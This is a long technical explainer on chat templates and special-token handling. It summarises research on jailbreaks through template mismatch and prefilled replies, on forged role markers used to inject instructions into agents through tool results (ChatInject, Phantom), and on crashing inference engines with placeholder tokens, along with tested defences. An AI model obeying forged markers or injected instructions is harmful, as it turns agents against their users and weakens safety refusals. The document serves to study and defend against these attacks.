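The faults described above suggest which conversations to include: a developer message, two assistant messages in a row, a tool call with no text, and a tool result as the last message, with reasoning on and off. Tool arguments need their own cases. Gemma 4's template used to write an empty value as "None" instead of "null", and put a second pair of braces around arguments that arrived as text. jscott3201 points out that the model usually still gave a plausible answer, so the template's fault looked like a weakness of the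 model.

Modified templates also need tests for what should stay the same. With both of its reasoning options off, jscott3201's template must produce the same output as Google's, byte for byte, except where it fixes a fault. The tests check this on 21 cases.

If a team saves a faulty template's output as the reference for a test, fixing the fault will make the test fail. The contributor to Kimi K3 had a better reference in Moonshot's own Python renderer, and the new Jinja template matched it on all 24,000 randomly generated conversations. It also matched on 300 conversations in llama.cpp's version of Jinja. But another developer found that a tool call followed by its result caused an error in llama.cpp, because a variable called "items" had the same name as a built-in function. Renaming the variable fixed the error, and the developer's 28 reference tests then passed. Developers therefore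 have to test a template in the engine that will serve the model.

The contributor also maintains ChatLint, a program that checks templates for general faults such as unmatched markers or earlier messages that change. Only 14 of the 786 templates in its collection pass without an error or a warning, though a warning doesn't necessarily mean that the model performs worse.

Tests of the rendered text can't show which of two formats the model handles better, as the dispute over Gemma 4's line break showed. Moonshot therefore gives companies that host its models a set of behavioural tests, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. One test checks whether the model calls tools in the same cases as it does on Moonshot's service, and whether the arguments have the required structure.

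## What happens when the template does not match the model's training?

A mismatched template can make a model's answers worse, and it can make the model more willing to answer harmful requests. The two effects don't always come together. Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, removed the chat template from six open models and measured both. They tested quality on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and safety on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. With their normal templates, five of the models answered fewer than 3% of the harmful requests, and DeepSeek 7B answered about 12%. Without a template, the results were:

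| Model | Harmful requests answered | Drop in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 73.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 30.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.8% | 22.7% |

Without a chat template, DeepSeek 7B kept most of its accuracy but lost most of its refusals, while Qwen2.5 7B did roughly the opposite. Qwen2.5's low attack success rate may overstate its safety, because models without a template often produce repetitive nonsense, which Shen and colleagues counted as a failed attack.

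### Benchmark scores depend on the template

Many researchers measure quality with lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that runs benchmarks on language models. According to its documentation, the option `--apply_chat_template` turns on a model's chat template. Besides adding role markers, this changes the format of the solved examples that benchmarks often include before the real question. Each example becomes a user message followed by an assistant message, unless the user turns that off separately. The program also drops the space it normally puts between a question and its answer, because the assistant marker now separates them.

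In some multiple-choice tests, the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead of having the model write one. The program can't run these tests through a service that accepts only lists of messages. To use the chat format, a researcher has to find a service that accepts already formatted text and have the program apply the template.

Hugging Face warns of "drastically worse performance" with the wrong markers, but the right template doesn't always raise scores. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compares six models on 200 maths questions with and without their own templates, using the same solved example in the prompt each time. The template lowered accuracy for all six, and the drop was usually large. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, also reports that some chat models occasionally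 did better without a template.

The type of task may explain part of this. A maths prompt with a solved example gives the model a pattern to continue, which even a base model can do. The results were different for open questions in *The Price of Format* (2025), where models answered each of 805 questions 32 times and another model picked the best answer to each question. Bare prompts produced more varied but weaker answers than the full template. But instructions in natural language did better than the full template, so special tokens weren't essential to good answers.

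Turning on the template can also create a mismatch. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticises the harness's chat version of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because it puts a prompt to think step by step in the assistant's answer. Qwen3 learned to reason between its reasoning tags, which this prompt prevents it from doing.

A score therefore means little unless the researcher reports the format. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) reports it for each benchmark. It used the chat format for one maths test and a programming test, and plain text for another maths test.

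### ChatBug

The best-known study of the effect on refusals is from 2024. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, pointed out that developers train a model to follow a template, but nothing forces the person writing the prompt to follow it. They wrote a correct prompt with one user message as:

```
x = b + r1 + m + e + b + r2
```

The plus signs join sequences of tokens. The token *b* opens a message and *e* closes it, *r1* and *r2* name the user and assistant roles, and *m* is what the user wrote. The final *b* and *r2* are the generation prompt.

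An attacker can depart from this formula in two ways:

```
format mismatch:    x' = b' + r1' + m + e' + b' + r2'
message overflow:   x' = b + r1 + m + e + b + r2 + s
```

In a format mismatch, the attacker changes or removes some or all of the markers and leaves the message unchanged. In a message overflow, the markers stay correct, but the attacker's text extends into the assistant's turn. The extra text *s* begins a reply that complies with the request, and the model continues it.

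Jiang and colleagues tried these attacks on eight models with the same 520 AdvBench requests. Four were open models, and the others were GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. They scored the replies in two ways. One method searched each reply for typical phrases of refusal and counted it as harmful if there were none. The other gave the reply to Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content. This moderator produced the following attack success rates for the open models:

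| Model | Own template | No markers | ChatML | Vicuna's format | Own template, reply begun by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | Same as its own | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 84.2% |

The phrase search gave higher figures when the markers were missing, 90.6% for Vicuna and 65.4% for Llama 3. It counts any reply without a refusal, even a meaningless one, so the moderator's figures are more reliable. The researchers could remove the markers for only one closed model, GPT-3.5, where the moderator's rate rose from 6.3% to 76.9%.

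Replacing the template with another known one often had little effect. Llama 3 remained safe in ChatML and in Vicuna's format, and Mistral gave fewer harmful answers in either than in its own. Jiang and colleagues concluded that safety training can transfer between templates. Vicuna was the exception, and they checked whether its tokenizer was the cause. Vicuna answered 37.9% of the requests in ChatML, and Llama 2 only 3.3%. The two models have the same vocabulary and split ChatML's markers into the same pieces, so the difference must come from training.

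### Newer models

The models in ChatBug are now several generations old, but later studies have found the same weakness in open models from 2024 and 2025. When Shen and colleagues tested models without a template, they directly repeated one ChatBug attack. They also tried the other ChatBug attacks on six larger models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. Even the most successful attack on each model worked on only 22.3% of requests on average.

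Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed parts of the template separately. They used HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and measured how often three small models complied:

| Model | Full template | No start or end tokens | No role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
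| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |

Every full or partial removal of the template made every model tested less safe, but by widely varying amounts. Qwen2.5 complied most often when only its role markers were missing, so an incomplete template can be worse than none. These experiments cover open models, mostly small ones. None removed the template of a current closed model, because the companies that run those models don't allow it.

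### Why refusals may not carry over

Developers usually do safety training in a single chat format, so every example contains the same markers. The model is supposed to refuse because a request is harmful, but its refusals can come to depend partly on the markers too, since the training examples never include a harmful request without them.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this a formatting shortcut in *DeShortcut-Align*. They used StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, to test a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after safety training. Before training, the model responded safely to 35.1% of the requests with the template and 34.5% without it. After training, the figures were 99.0% and 77.7%. Training made the model safer in both cases but widened the gap from 0.6 to 21.3 percentage points. Qwen3 4B, as released, gave safe responses 93.0% of the time with the template and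 65.2% without it, a gap of 27.8 points. Liu and colleagues also removed a wrapper from pre-training in these tests, so the role markers may not account for the whole difference.

Budathoki and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a different result. They trained small models to imitate larger ones on harmless tasks (distillation), then tested them all with the normal chat template. Gemma's rate of harmful answers on the SORRY-Bench benchmark rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when the training data used the chat template, but only to 19.2% when it was plain text. They suspect that harmless examples in the chat format overwrite the link between the role markers and refusal.

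This link can't be the full explanation. Of the same models tested on plain text, the one trained with the chat template was again less safe, at 71.5% against 41.0%. If refusal depended only on the markers, training in the chat format should have done less damage outside it. ChatBug's results with borrowed templates also suggest that refusal depends on more than the markers. A model may respond to general signs that it is in a conversation, which another developer's template still provides but plain text doesn't.

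### Training against a mismatch

Jiang and colleagues tested defenses on Vicuna, the most vulnerable of their open models. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly reduced harmful answers from 40.4% to 16.3% when the prompt had no template markers, and from 89.4% to 63.3% when the attacker began the reply with a standard phrase. The reminder barely helped when the attacker tailored the opening to the request. A method that changes how the model chooses its next token didn't reduce harmful answers in either of the first two cases.

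Adversarial training worked much better. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on mismatched and overflowing prompts, each paired with a refusal. After 20 passes through the data, the rate of harmful answers fell to 0.0% for prompts without markers and to between 2% and 6% for the overflow attacks. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation scored out of 10, also fell from 6.28 to 6.02, which they considered a significant loss.

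The trade-off is less clear than it appears from those two scores. In another run, the researchers mixed in ordinary conversations and trained for 5 passes. The model then scored 6.36, better than before the repair, but still gave harmful answers to a third of the requests in ChatML. They also tested the defence only on the kinds of attack they had trained against.

Liu and colleagues use a more targeted method. During safety training, they run each example twice, once normally and once with the template's tokens hidden from the model's attention, and train the model to give the same safe answer both times. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the average gap between results with and without the template from 12.8 to 4.8 points across three tests. Safety with the template did not decline, and the average score on reasoning and knowledge tests fell by 1.4 points. The complete method,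 which also trains on harmless requests that contain alarming words, narrowed the gap less for Qwen3 4B, from 15.8 to 12.9 points with supervised training, though reinforcement learning brought it down to 5.4.

### Continuing a reply that someone else began

Message overflow is a hostile use of prefilling. Safety training makes a model likely to refuse a harmful request at the very start of its reply. If the reply already begins with several words of agreement, the model is past the point where it would normally refuse, and a refusal no longer fits the text it is continuing.

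*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested these attacks on 50 open models, including Llama 4, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7. The tests used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about weapons, and 23 kinds of prefilled opening with five versions of each. Every model was vulnerable. For nearly all the leading models, at least one opening worked on almost every request, and larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

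An attacker with 115 attempts per request has a great advantage, so the results with prefilling should be compared with results from the same number of attempts without it. Without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Other models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, refused far more often unless the researchers began the reply for them.

With reasoning models, an attacker can write the start of either the reasoning or the final answer. Many of these models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the answer. Struppek and colleagues counted such cases as successful attacks because the harmful reasoning was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B resisted better when the attacker wrote the start of its reasoning, and the attack succeeded on only 25% of the requests. It was as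 vulnerable as the other models when the attacker wrote the start of its final answer.

### Who can cause a mismatch

Anyone who hosts a model can change its template, leave it out or write the start of the reply. Customers can do the same on a service that passes their raw text to the model without adding markers. Microsoft's Azure offered this access to GPT-3.5 when Jiang and colleagues ran their tests, which let them remove the markers from a closed model's input. OpenAI's own service allowed neither attack. Anthropic's service applied the template itself but let developers write the start of Claude's reply (prefilling), so only the overflow attack was possible. In 2026, Struppek and colleagues found that several providers still allowed prefilling.

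A mismatch is mostly a convenience for someone who hosts a model and wants harmful answers, because they could also download a version whose refusals another user has removed by editing the weights. Struppek and colleagues found that three such models complied with 78% to 98% of the harmful requests without any prefilling. A mismatch matters more to an honest operator, who can cause one with an accidental edit or the wrong template file and weaken the model's refusals without seeing an error.

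A user of an ordinary chat application controls only *m* in the formula. The service adds the markers around it, and the user can't remove them or write in the assistant's turn. The user can still type characters that look like a marker, and the tokenizer determines whether the model receives them as a real marker.

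## Can text in a message turn into real special tokens?

Text in a message can turn into real special tokens, and in most open models it does so by default. In a step called special-token parsing, the tokenizer replaces any string in the prompt that matches a special token with that token's reserved ID. It has no record of where the text came from, so a role marker that a user typed, or that a search tool found on a web page, gets the same ID as one the template inserted.

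### One question, two sets of tokens

Suppose someone is learning about Phi-3-mini and asks, "What does this marker mean?", but types the model's assistant marker in place of the words "this marker". The table shows where the single special token and the six ordinary ones that Willison printed would appear in the prompt:

| Part of the prompt | Parsing on for the whole prompt | Message content encoded as ordinary text |
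|---|---|---|
| User marker from the template | Special token | Special token |
| "What does" | Ordinary tokens | Ordinary tokens |
| Assistant marker typed by the user | **32001** | **529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958** |
| "mean?" | Ordinary tokens | Ordinary tokens |
| Closing marker from the template | Special token | Special token |
| Assistant marker from the template | 32001 | 32001 |

The six ordinary tokens are `<`, `|`, `ass`, `istant`, `|` and `>`. A model that receives them can read the question as the user wrote it.

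When parsing is on, the model receives token ID 32001 twice, and nothing shows that the template wrote only one of them. The user's message seems to end after "What does", and "mean?" looks like the start of the assistant's reply. This user would probably just get a confused answer, but an attacker could use the same fault to add a complete message in another role.

### Karpathy's warning and today's defaults

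In August 2024 Willison passed on a warning from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy warned that tokenizers that parse special tokens in their input cause accidents at best and security holes "equivalent to SQL injection attacks" at worst. A year earlier, Hugging Face had added a `split_special_tokens` option to Transformers, which breaks special tokens into ordinary ones and is off by default. Willison thought the library's function for rendering and tokenizing a conversation in one call should handle the problem, but he wanted someone to confirm it.

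In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) examined the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and kept the 256 that had a chat template and a tokenizer they could test. They rendered sample conversations to find which reserved tokens each template uses, then put those tokens in a user message as ordinary text. All 256 tokenizers turned such text into at least one real control token. The function that Willison had recommended failed to prevent this for 99.6% of them.

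Turning on `split_special_tokens` still left 56.6% of the tokenizers open to forgery. The option covers only tokens that the model's developer has registered as special, and many developers register the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. The tokenizer still gives each of these a single reserved ID. In Qwen3.8-27B, six of the eight control tokens that the template uses fall outside the option. The results for some of the larger developers were:

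| Developer | Tokenizers tested | Still forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |

The gap matters most for agents, which read web pages, emails and files through tools. In Qwen3's format, the option doesn't even cover the tags that separate tool results from the user's words.

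The option is also hard to use in an inference engine. If a developer applies it to a finished prompt, it splits the template's own markers along with any forged ones. In *Token Injection*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding and Xu estimated that about 0% of open models turn it on and noted that engines would not start with it enabled.

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has a stricter default. Its `encode` function raises an error if the input contains text that matches a special token, and the programmer has to choose whether to allow the token or encode it as ordinary text. This check protects only developers who run the tokenizer themselves.

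vLLM turns a marker inside a tool result into the real token, according to Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. Its safeguard against a second beginning-of-sequence token doesn't help, since it leaves parsing on. But vLLM also accepts prompts as token IDs, so a developer can encode the messages safely elsewhere and send the result.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026) describes special tokens as markers that ["can never appear inside message content"](the paper).

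### How llama.cpp tracks message text

Software can keep message text from turning into real special tokens only if it encodes that text separately from the template, so it has to know which text came from a message. llama.cpp once used a template engine called minja, which didn't keep track of this. In *minja.hpp*, its developer, ochafik, warned that a user could write a message that looked like a system prompt or a tool result. There was no standard way to escape special tokens, so he told developers to clean up messages themselves before rendering. He didn't recommend a method because each model reacts differently.

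The engine that replaced minja has a feature called input marking. According to llama.cpp, it attaches a flag, `is_input`, to every string that comes from the conversation. The flag stays with the text when the template changes it, for example to lowercase. When the template puts message text next to its own, the engine keeps them as separate parts. The question about the assistant marker would produce three:

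| Part | `is_input` |
|---|---|
| User marker, line break | false |
| "What does", the typed marker, "mean?" | true |
| Closing marker, line break, assistant marker | false |

A program that receives this list can parse special tokens in the parts marked false and treat the rest as ordinary text.

The method has side effects. Some templates build a role marker from the role's name in the request, and the engine counts that name as input, so the marker no longer works. Others add a space before each message for the tokenizer to combine with the first word, but the space now belongs to the template and becomes a separate token. The rules also leave a gap when a template uses Jinja's join function. The result counts as input only if every piece does, so message text joined to template text no longer counts as input.

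llama.cpp leaves the decision about parsing to the program that uses the engine, such as its own server. A copy of llama.cpp's chat code from April 2026 renders the template into marked parts, then immediately combines them into one plain string and returns that. The flags are gone before the tokenizer runs. In that version, the feature recorded where the text came from but didn't stop a forged marker from becoming a real one.

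### What an attacker gains

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Separator Injection Attack*, tested forged role markers on Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2. They began by putting two harmless tasks in one message and scoring the models from 1 (followed only the first task) to -1 (followed only the second). They tried each pair in both orders. The average score was 0.25 when the tasks were on separate lines and -0.91 when a user marker stood between them. The marker made the models treat the second task as the current request and mostly ignore the first.

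An attacker can exploit this by putting a marker before an injected instruction. Li and colleagues added forged markers to three known kinds of prompt injection, which raised the attack success rate by an average of 18.2 percentage points. The gain was about 25 points for attacks meant to make the model output a particular sentence or a dangerous command, and smaller for attacks meant to extract a secret. They also tried a method in which another language model keeps rewriting the attack. On a small sample, forged markers raised that method's success rate from 86% to 100% and cut the average number of attempts from 28 to 8.8.

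These gains don't come from special tokens alone. Vicuna's role markers are ordinary words such as "USER", and for two of the four goals the researchers also forged an assistant reply containing the output they wanted.

Zhan and colleagues isolated the effect of the token ID. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. Their forged text closed the tool message and opened a system message with the instruction. They gave each model exactly the same characters in two encodings, and counted a success when the model called the attacker's tool:

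| Model | Forged markers as real special tokens | Same markers as ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 75.3% |

Splitting a marker also makes the prompt longer, which might itself have reduced the attack's success. To check this, the researchers kept the special tokens and split ordinary words until the prompt was equally long. Success stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack, so the extra length didn't cause the drop. The researchers suggest that models learn to treat special tokens as proof of a new message because, in the later stages of training, the tokens appear only at real message boundaries.

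The exception is Qwen3 8B, which obeyed the markers nearly as often when they were encoded as ordinary text as when they were special tokens. An earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues found no difference between the two encodings on the same model, but it had little room to detect one because the probability it measured, that of the attacker's tool call, was already above 99%.

The markers that `split_special_tokens` misses are also useful to attackers. Zhan and colleagues tested forged text built only from tool markers. On every model that had such markers, the attack's success rate was 9.4 to 19.9 points higher when the markers were real special tokens than when the same text was in ordinary tokens.

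### Crashing the engine

Special tokens also control the software around the model. In a model that accepts images or video, placeholder tokens mark where each file belongs in the prompt, and the engine uses them to match the prompt to the uploaded files. Ding and Xu sent text that contained placeholders but no files. vLLM counted the placeholders, looked up the size of the first video in an empty list, and crashed.

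One request could crash vLLM or Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers. Crashing NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM took two requests. The first left it in a faulty state, and the second crashed the process on the graphics chip. An engine often serves hundreds of people at once, so a single user can interrupt the service for everyone. Ding and Xu also ran an automated search for ways to read or change other users' conversations, but found none.

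They reported the problem in July and August 2025. Their slides list vLLM, Google, NVIDIA's cloud service and Microsoft as having fixed it. The developers of TensorRT-LLM, SGLang, Ollama and Hugging Face's engine had not responded. The developers of MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, did not consider it a vulnerability.

The version number is a better guide than the slides to whether a vLLM installation is vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 as vulnerable. The severity is medium because the flaw affects availability but doesn't expose data. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In vllm* adds that in some installations the crashed process stays down until someone restarts it.

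### Repairs and their costs

A developer can delete markers from messages, replace them with a placeholder word, escape them, reject the message, or encode the content separately. Yang and colleagues compared four of these on five open models, using similar-looking characters as the form of escaping. They measured how often a forged user message succeeded. They also asked 200 questions about text that contained markers, such as copying it exactly or counting the markers:

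| Treatment of markers in a message | Correct answers about markers | Forged user message succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 99.9% |
| Delete | 2.2% | 74.6% |
| Replace with a placeholder | 23.0% | 77.8% |
| Escape with similar-looking characters | 24.1% | 94.7% |
| Encode as ordinary tokens | 59.9% | 92.8% |

Deletion would turn the question about Phi-3's marker into "What does mean?". This is a serious problem for a coding assistant that has to edit a chat template, or for anyone who wants help with a log file. Doing nothing also gives poor results, because a model copying a marker may produce the real token and end its own reply. None of the treatments noticeably affected ordinary tasks without markers.

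Rejecting messages that contain markers keeps the text intact but blocks legitimate messages, and an agent may fail when a web page mentions a marker. The template for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, rejects messages with certain markers for reasoning and final answers. llama.cpp disables this check to avoid the error, and a code comment calls the workaround "a temporary hack".

Separate encoding preserves the text best. Yang and colleagues do it with a second copy of the tokenizer that has no list of special tokens. They render the conversation with a placeholder for each message, convert the template's markers directly to IDs, and pass everything else to the second tokenizer. It handles message text together with any ordinary template text beside it, which avoids llama.cpp's problem with spaces. The guarantee is:

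```
E(t) ∩ C = ∅    for every text t
```

Here *C* is the set of control token IDs that the template uses, and *E(t)* is the set of IDs that the second tokenizer produces from a message *t*. *C* and *E(t)* have no IDs in common, whatever the attacker writes. This guarantee requires the developer to send token IDs to the engine instead of text, and it does not hold for a service that accepts IDs from its customers.

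The guarantee covers only token IDs, not the model's behaviour, which is why separate encoding barely reduced the attacks in the table. Even without any markers, the injected instruction succeeded 62.5% of the time. Separate encoding made a much larger difference for some models when the system message told them to treat the user's text as data. Forged user messages then succeeded 98.3% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B with real special tokens and 50.0% with ordinary ones. For Ministral 3 8B, the rate fell from 99.0% to 23.3%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attack succeeded almost every time with either kind of token.

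The repair can also make attacks more successful. With the simpler system message, separate encoding raised the average success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%. The forged text then stayed inside the user's message, where the models were more likely to follow it.

A message can keep some of the effect of special tokens even after they are all removed. Ordinary tokens with similar internal representations can partly replace them, and *MetaBreak* (2025) used such tokens to get past filters that delete special tokens. Zhan and colleagues let an attacker try over 100 alternative spellings against separate encoding, and the best one came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the original attack's success rate, depending on the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* also notes that models often treat a forged marker as real even when the tokenizer treats it as regular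 text.

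## Do models obey role markers that are only ordinary text?

Many models obey role markers that are only ordinary text, though how readily depends on the model and the attack. Correct tokenization can keep a forged marker from becoming a special token, but the model can still read its characters and treat them as a change of speaker. An attacker may not even need a marker, since text that sounds like a user's request or the model's own reasoning can gain that role's authority.

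### Attacks that copy a chat format

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, hid an attacker's instruction in the result of a tool call and wrote it in four ways:

| Attacker's text | Without role markers | With role markers |
|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | A demand to ignore earlier instructions, then the attacker's request | The demand as a system message, the request as a user message |
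| Invented dialogue | Seven turns between a user and an assistant, with role names in plain words | The same turns between the target model's own markers |

The dialogue gives a plausible reason for the request and ends with the assistant agreeing to it. An attacker who plants text on a web page can't talk to the agent that reads it, so the attacker has to write the persuasion into the dialogue in advance.

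Chang and colleagues used InjecAgent, which tests a single tool result, and AgentDojo, which has the agent carry out a complete task in a simulated bank, travel service or Slack workspace. An attack in AgentDojo succeeds only if the agent completes every step the attacker wanted. They tested nine models, but their headline averages cover only the six open ones. For the single instruction, the attack success rates were:

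| Model | InjecAgent, no markers | InjecAgent, markers | AgentDojo, no markers | AgentDojo, markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.13% | 45.90% | 5.18% | 32.05% |

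The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, markers raised the attack success rate by 57.3 percentage points for GLM-4.5 and 1.2 for Grok-2. Grok-2's format uses a separator and role names in plain words, and Chang and colleagues suspect that models give such light markers less authority. Llama 4 was the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent and the least vulnerable on AgentDojo. It completed only 22.8% of AgentDojo's tasks without an attack, so its resistance there may be partly due to a lack of ability.

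The dialogue with markers succeeded even more often, averaging 52.33% on InjecAgent and about 39% on AgentDojo. Some of that success came from persuasion, since Qwen3 followed the dialogue in 60.9% of AgentDojo cases without markers, compared with 80.5% with them. But for Kimi K2 on AgentDojo, the dialogue with markers succeeded in 13.9% of cases, less than half as often as the single instruction with markers.

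These attacks also disrupted the user's task. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of AgentDojo tasks without an attack, 50.9% when a tool result contained the plain instruction, and 28.3% when the instruction had role markers.

Three defences that only change the prompt had little effect on Qwen3 and Grok-3. The first put delimiters around tool results and added an instruction to obey nothing between them. The second added a warning about instructions in tool results, including ones formatted as chat messages. The third repeated the user's request after each result. With any of these defences, attacks with role markers still succeeded more often than plain attacks did with no defence.

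Separate programs that scan tool results for injections made the attacks succeed less often. However, they discarded the whole result when they found something suspicious, and the agents then completed far fewer tasks. These detectors missed the dialogue more often when it had no role markers, so they seem to react mainly to the markers.

### Which tokens did those models receive?

Chang and colleagues reached every model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting the models. They sent text and never saw the token IDs. The forged markers became real ones if a host's tokenizer parsed special tokens in tool results, as most tokenizers do by default, and otherwise remained ordinary text. The averages therefore show how well the attack worked on hosted models, but not whether those models obey markers made of ordinary text.

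Three of their other experiments address that question more directly. In one, they wrote the markers in look-alike characters from other alphabets, so the markers couldn't match a special token. Success fell to about the level of the plain attack on all three models they tested. But the look-alikes also changed the text the model read, so the fall could come from losing the special tokens or from losing a recognisable marker.

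In another experiment, they randomly altered a tenth of the characters in the markers to get past filters that look for exact matches. The attacks still beat the plain ones on all three models. Some markers probably survived intact, however, so this may not show that damaged markers work. If each character has a one in ten chance of changing, a twelve-character marker has a 0.9¹², or about 28%, chance of staying intact. When Zhan and colleagues altered a tenth of the characters in the same way, the attack succeeded in 42.5% of cases on Qwen3 32B, against 37.6% with role names in plain words. On Seed-OSS-36B it did worse than plain words, at 21.4% against 31.1%.

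The third experiment tested attacks on one model that used another model's format. The target's vocabulary usually has no reserved ID for another model's marker, so the target receives the marker as ordinary text regardless of how the host runs the tokenizer. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed the attack in 57.2% of cases when it used GLM-4.5's own format and in at most 0.3% when it used any other model's. Kimi K2 followed the attack in 53.7% of cases when it used Qwen's format, but the Kimi K2 and Qwen formats share a closing marker, which the tokenizer may have converted into a real special token.

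On AgentDojo, foreign formats had more effect. GPT-OSS-120B followed the plain instruction in 0.3% of cases and the same instruction in Qwen's format in 10.8%. Qwen3 followed the plain instruction in 17.5% of cases and one in the GPT-OSS format in 36.0%. Both models responded to markers that were probably ordinary text, though much less than to their own markers.

Companies keep the formats of closed models secret, so Chang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with seven open formats. Qwen's format raised the average attack success rate from 4.4% to 29.6% on InjecAgent and from 7.6% to 23.5% on AgentDojo. Again, results varied widely. The GPT-OSS format raised success on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1% on AgentDojo, but five of the seven formats did worse than plain text on Gemini.

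Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models use formats similar to those of open models in the same family. Grok-3's results only partly support this. Grok-3 was most vulnerable to Grok-2's format on AgentDojo, but to the format of Google's Gemma on InjecAgent.

An attacker can also search for a format that works. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, built a system called Phantom that starts from 78 known templates, generates over 20,000 variants and uses an optimisation algorithm to choose among them. It scores candidates with a harmless test in which the model must number its replies. The forged history contains a second reply that the model never wrote. If the model numbers its next reply 3, it has counted the forged reply as its own.

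Phantom's average success rate on AgentDojo was 79.76%, compared with 54.09% for unmodified formats from open models and 39.86% for a conventional injection without role markers. The paper's introduction attributes the 79.76% figure to seven closed-source agents, but its results section also includes DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model.

Deng and colleagues then tested 942 commercial agents and found over 70 flaws, which the vendors confirmed. In one case, text in the comments of a public web page let an attacker take over a cloud desktop. One agent may have several flaws, so the count isn't a failure rate. As with ChatInject, nobody outside these companies can see which tokens the models received.

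### The same markers with and without special tokens

Zhan and colleagues ran open models themselves and controlled the token IDs, so their results answer the question more directly. The table sets them beside the look-alike experiment from ChatInject. "Plain" means an attack without role markers, and "imitation" means markers that can't become special tokens:

| Study and benchmark | Model | Plain | Imitation | Original markers |
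|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, AgentDojo | Qwen3 235B | 17.5% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| Chang and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Chang and colleagues, AgentDojo | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 1.5% | 17.2% |
| Zhan and colleagues, InjecAgent | Qwen3 8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 84.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, InjecAgent | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 98.2% |
| Zhan and colleagues, InjecAgent | GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.5% |
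| Zhan and colleagues, InjecAgent | Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 85.0% |

Chang and colleagues' imitations use different characters from the original markers, whose encoding is unknown. Zhan and colleagues imitate real special tokens using exactly the same characters. The rates in the last four rows are for instructions to call a harmful tool.

Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS followed many of the injected instructions, but markers in ordinary text gave the attacker no advantage over role names in plain words, including when the goal was to steal data. The markers helped the attacker a little on GLM-4.5 and accounted for most of the attack's success on Qwen3 8B.

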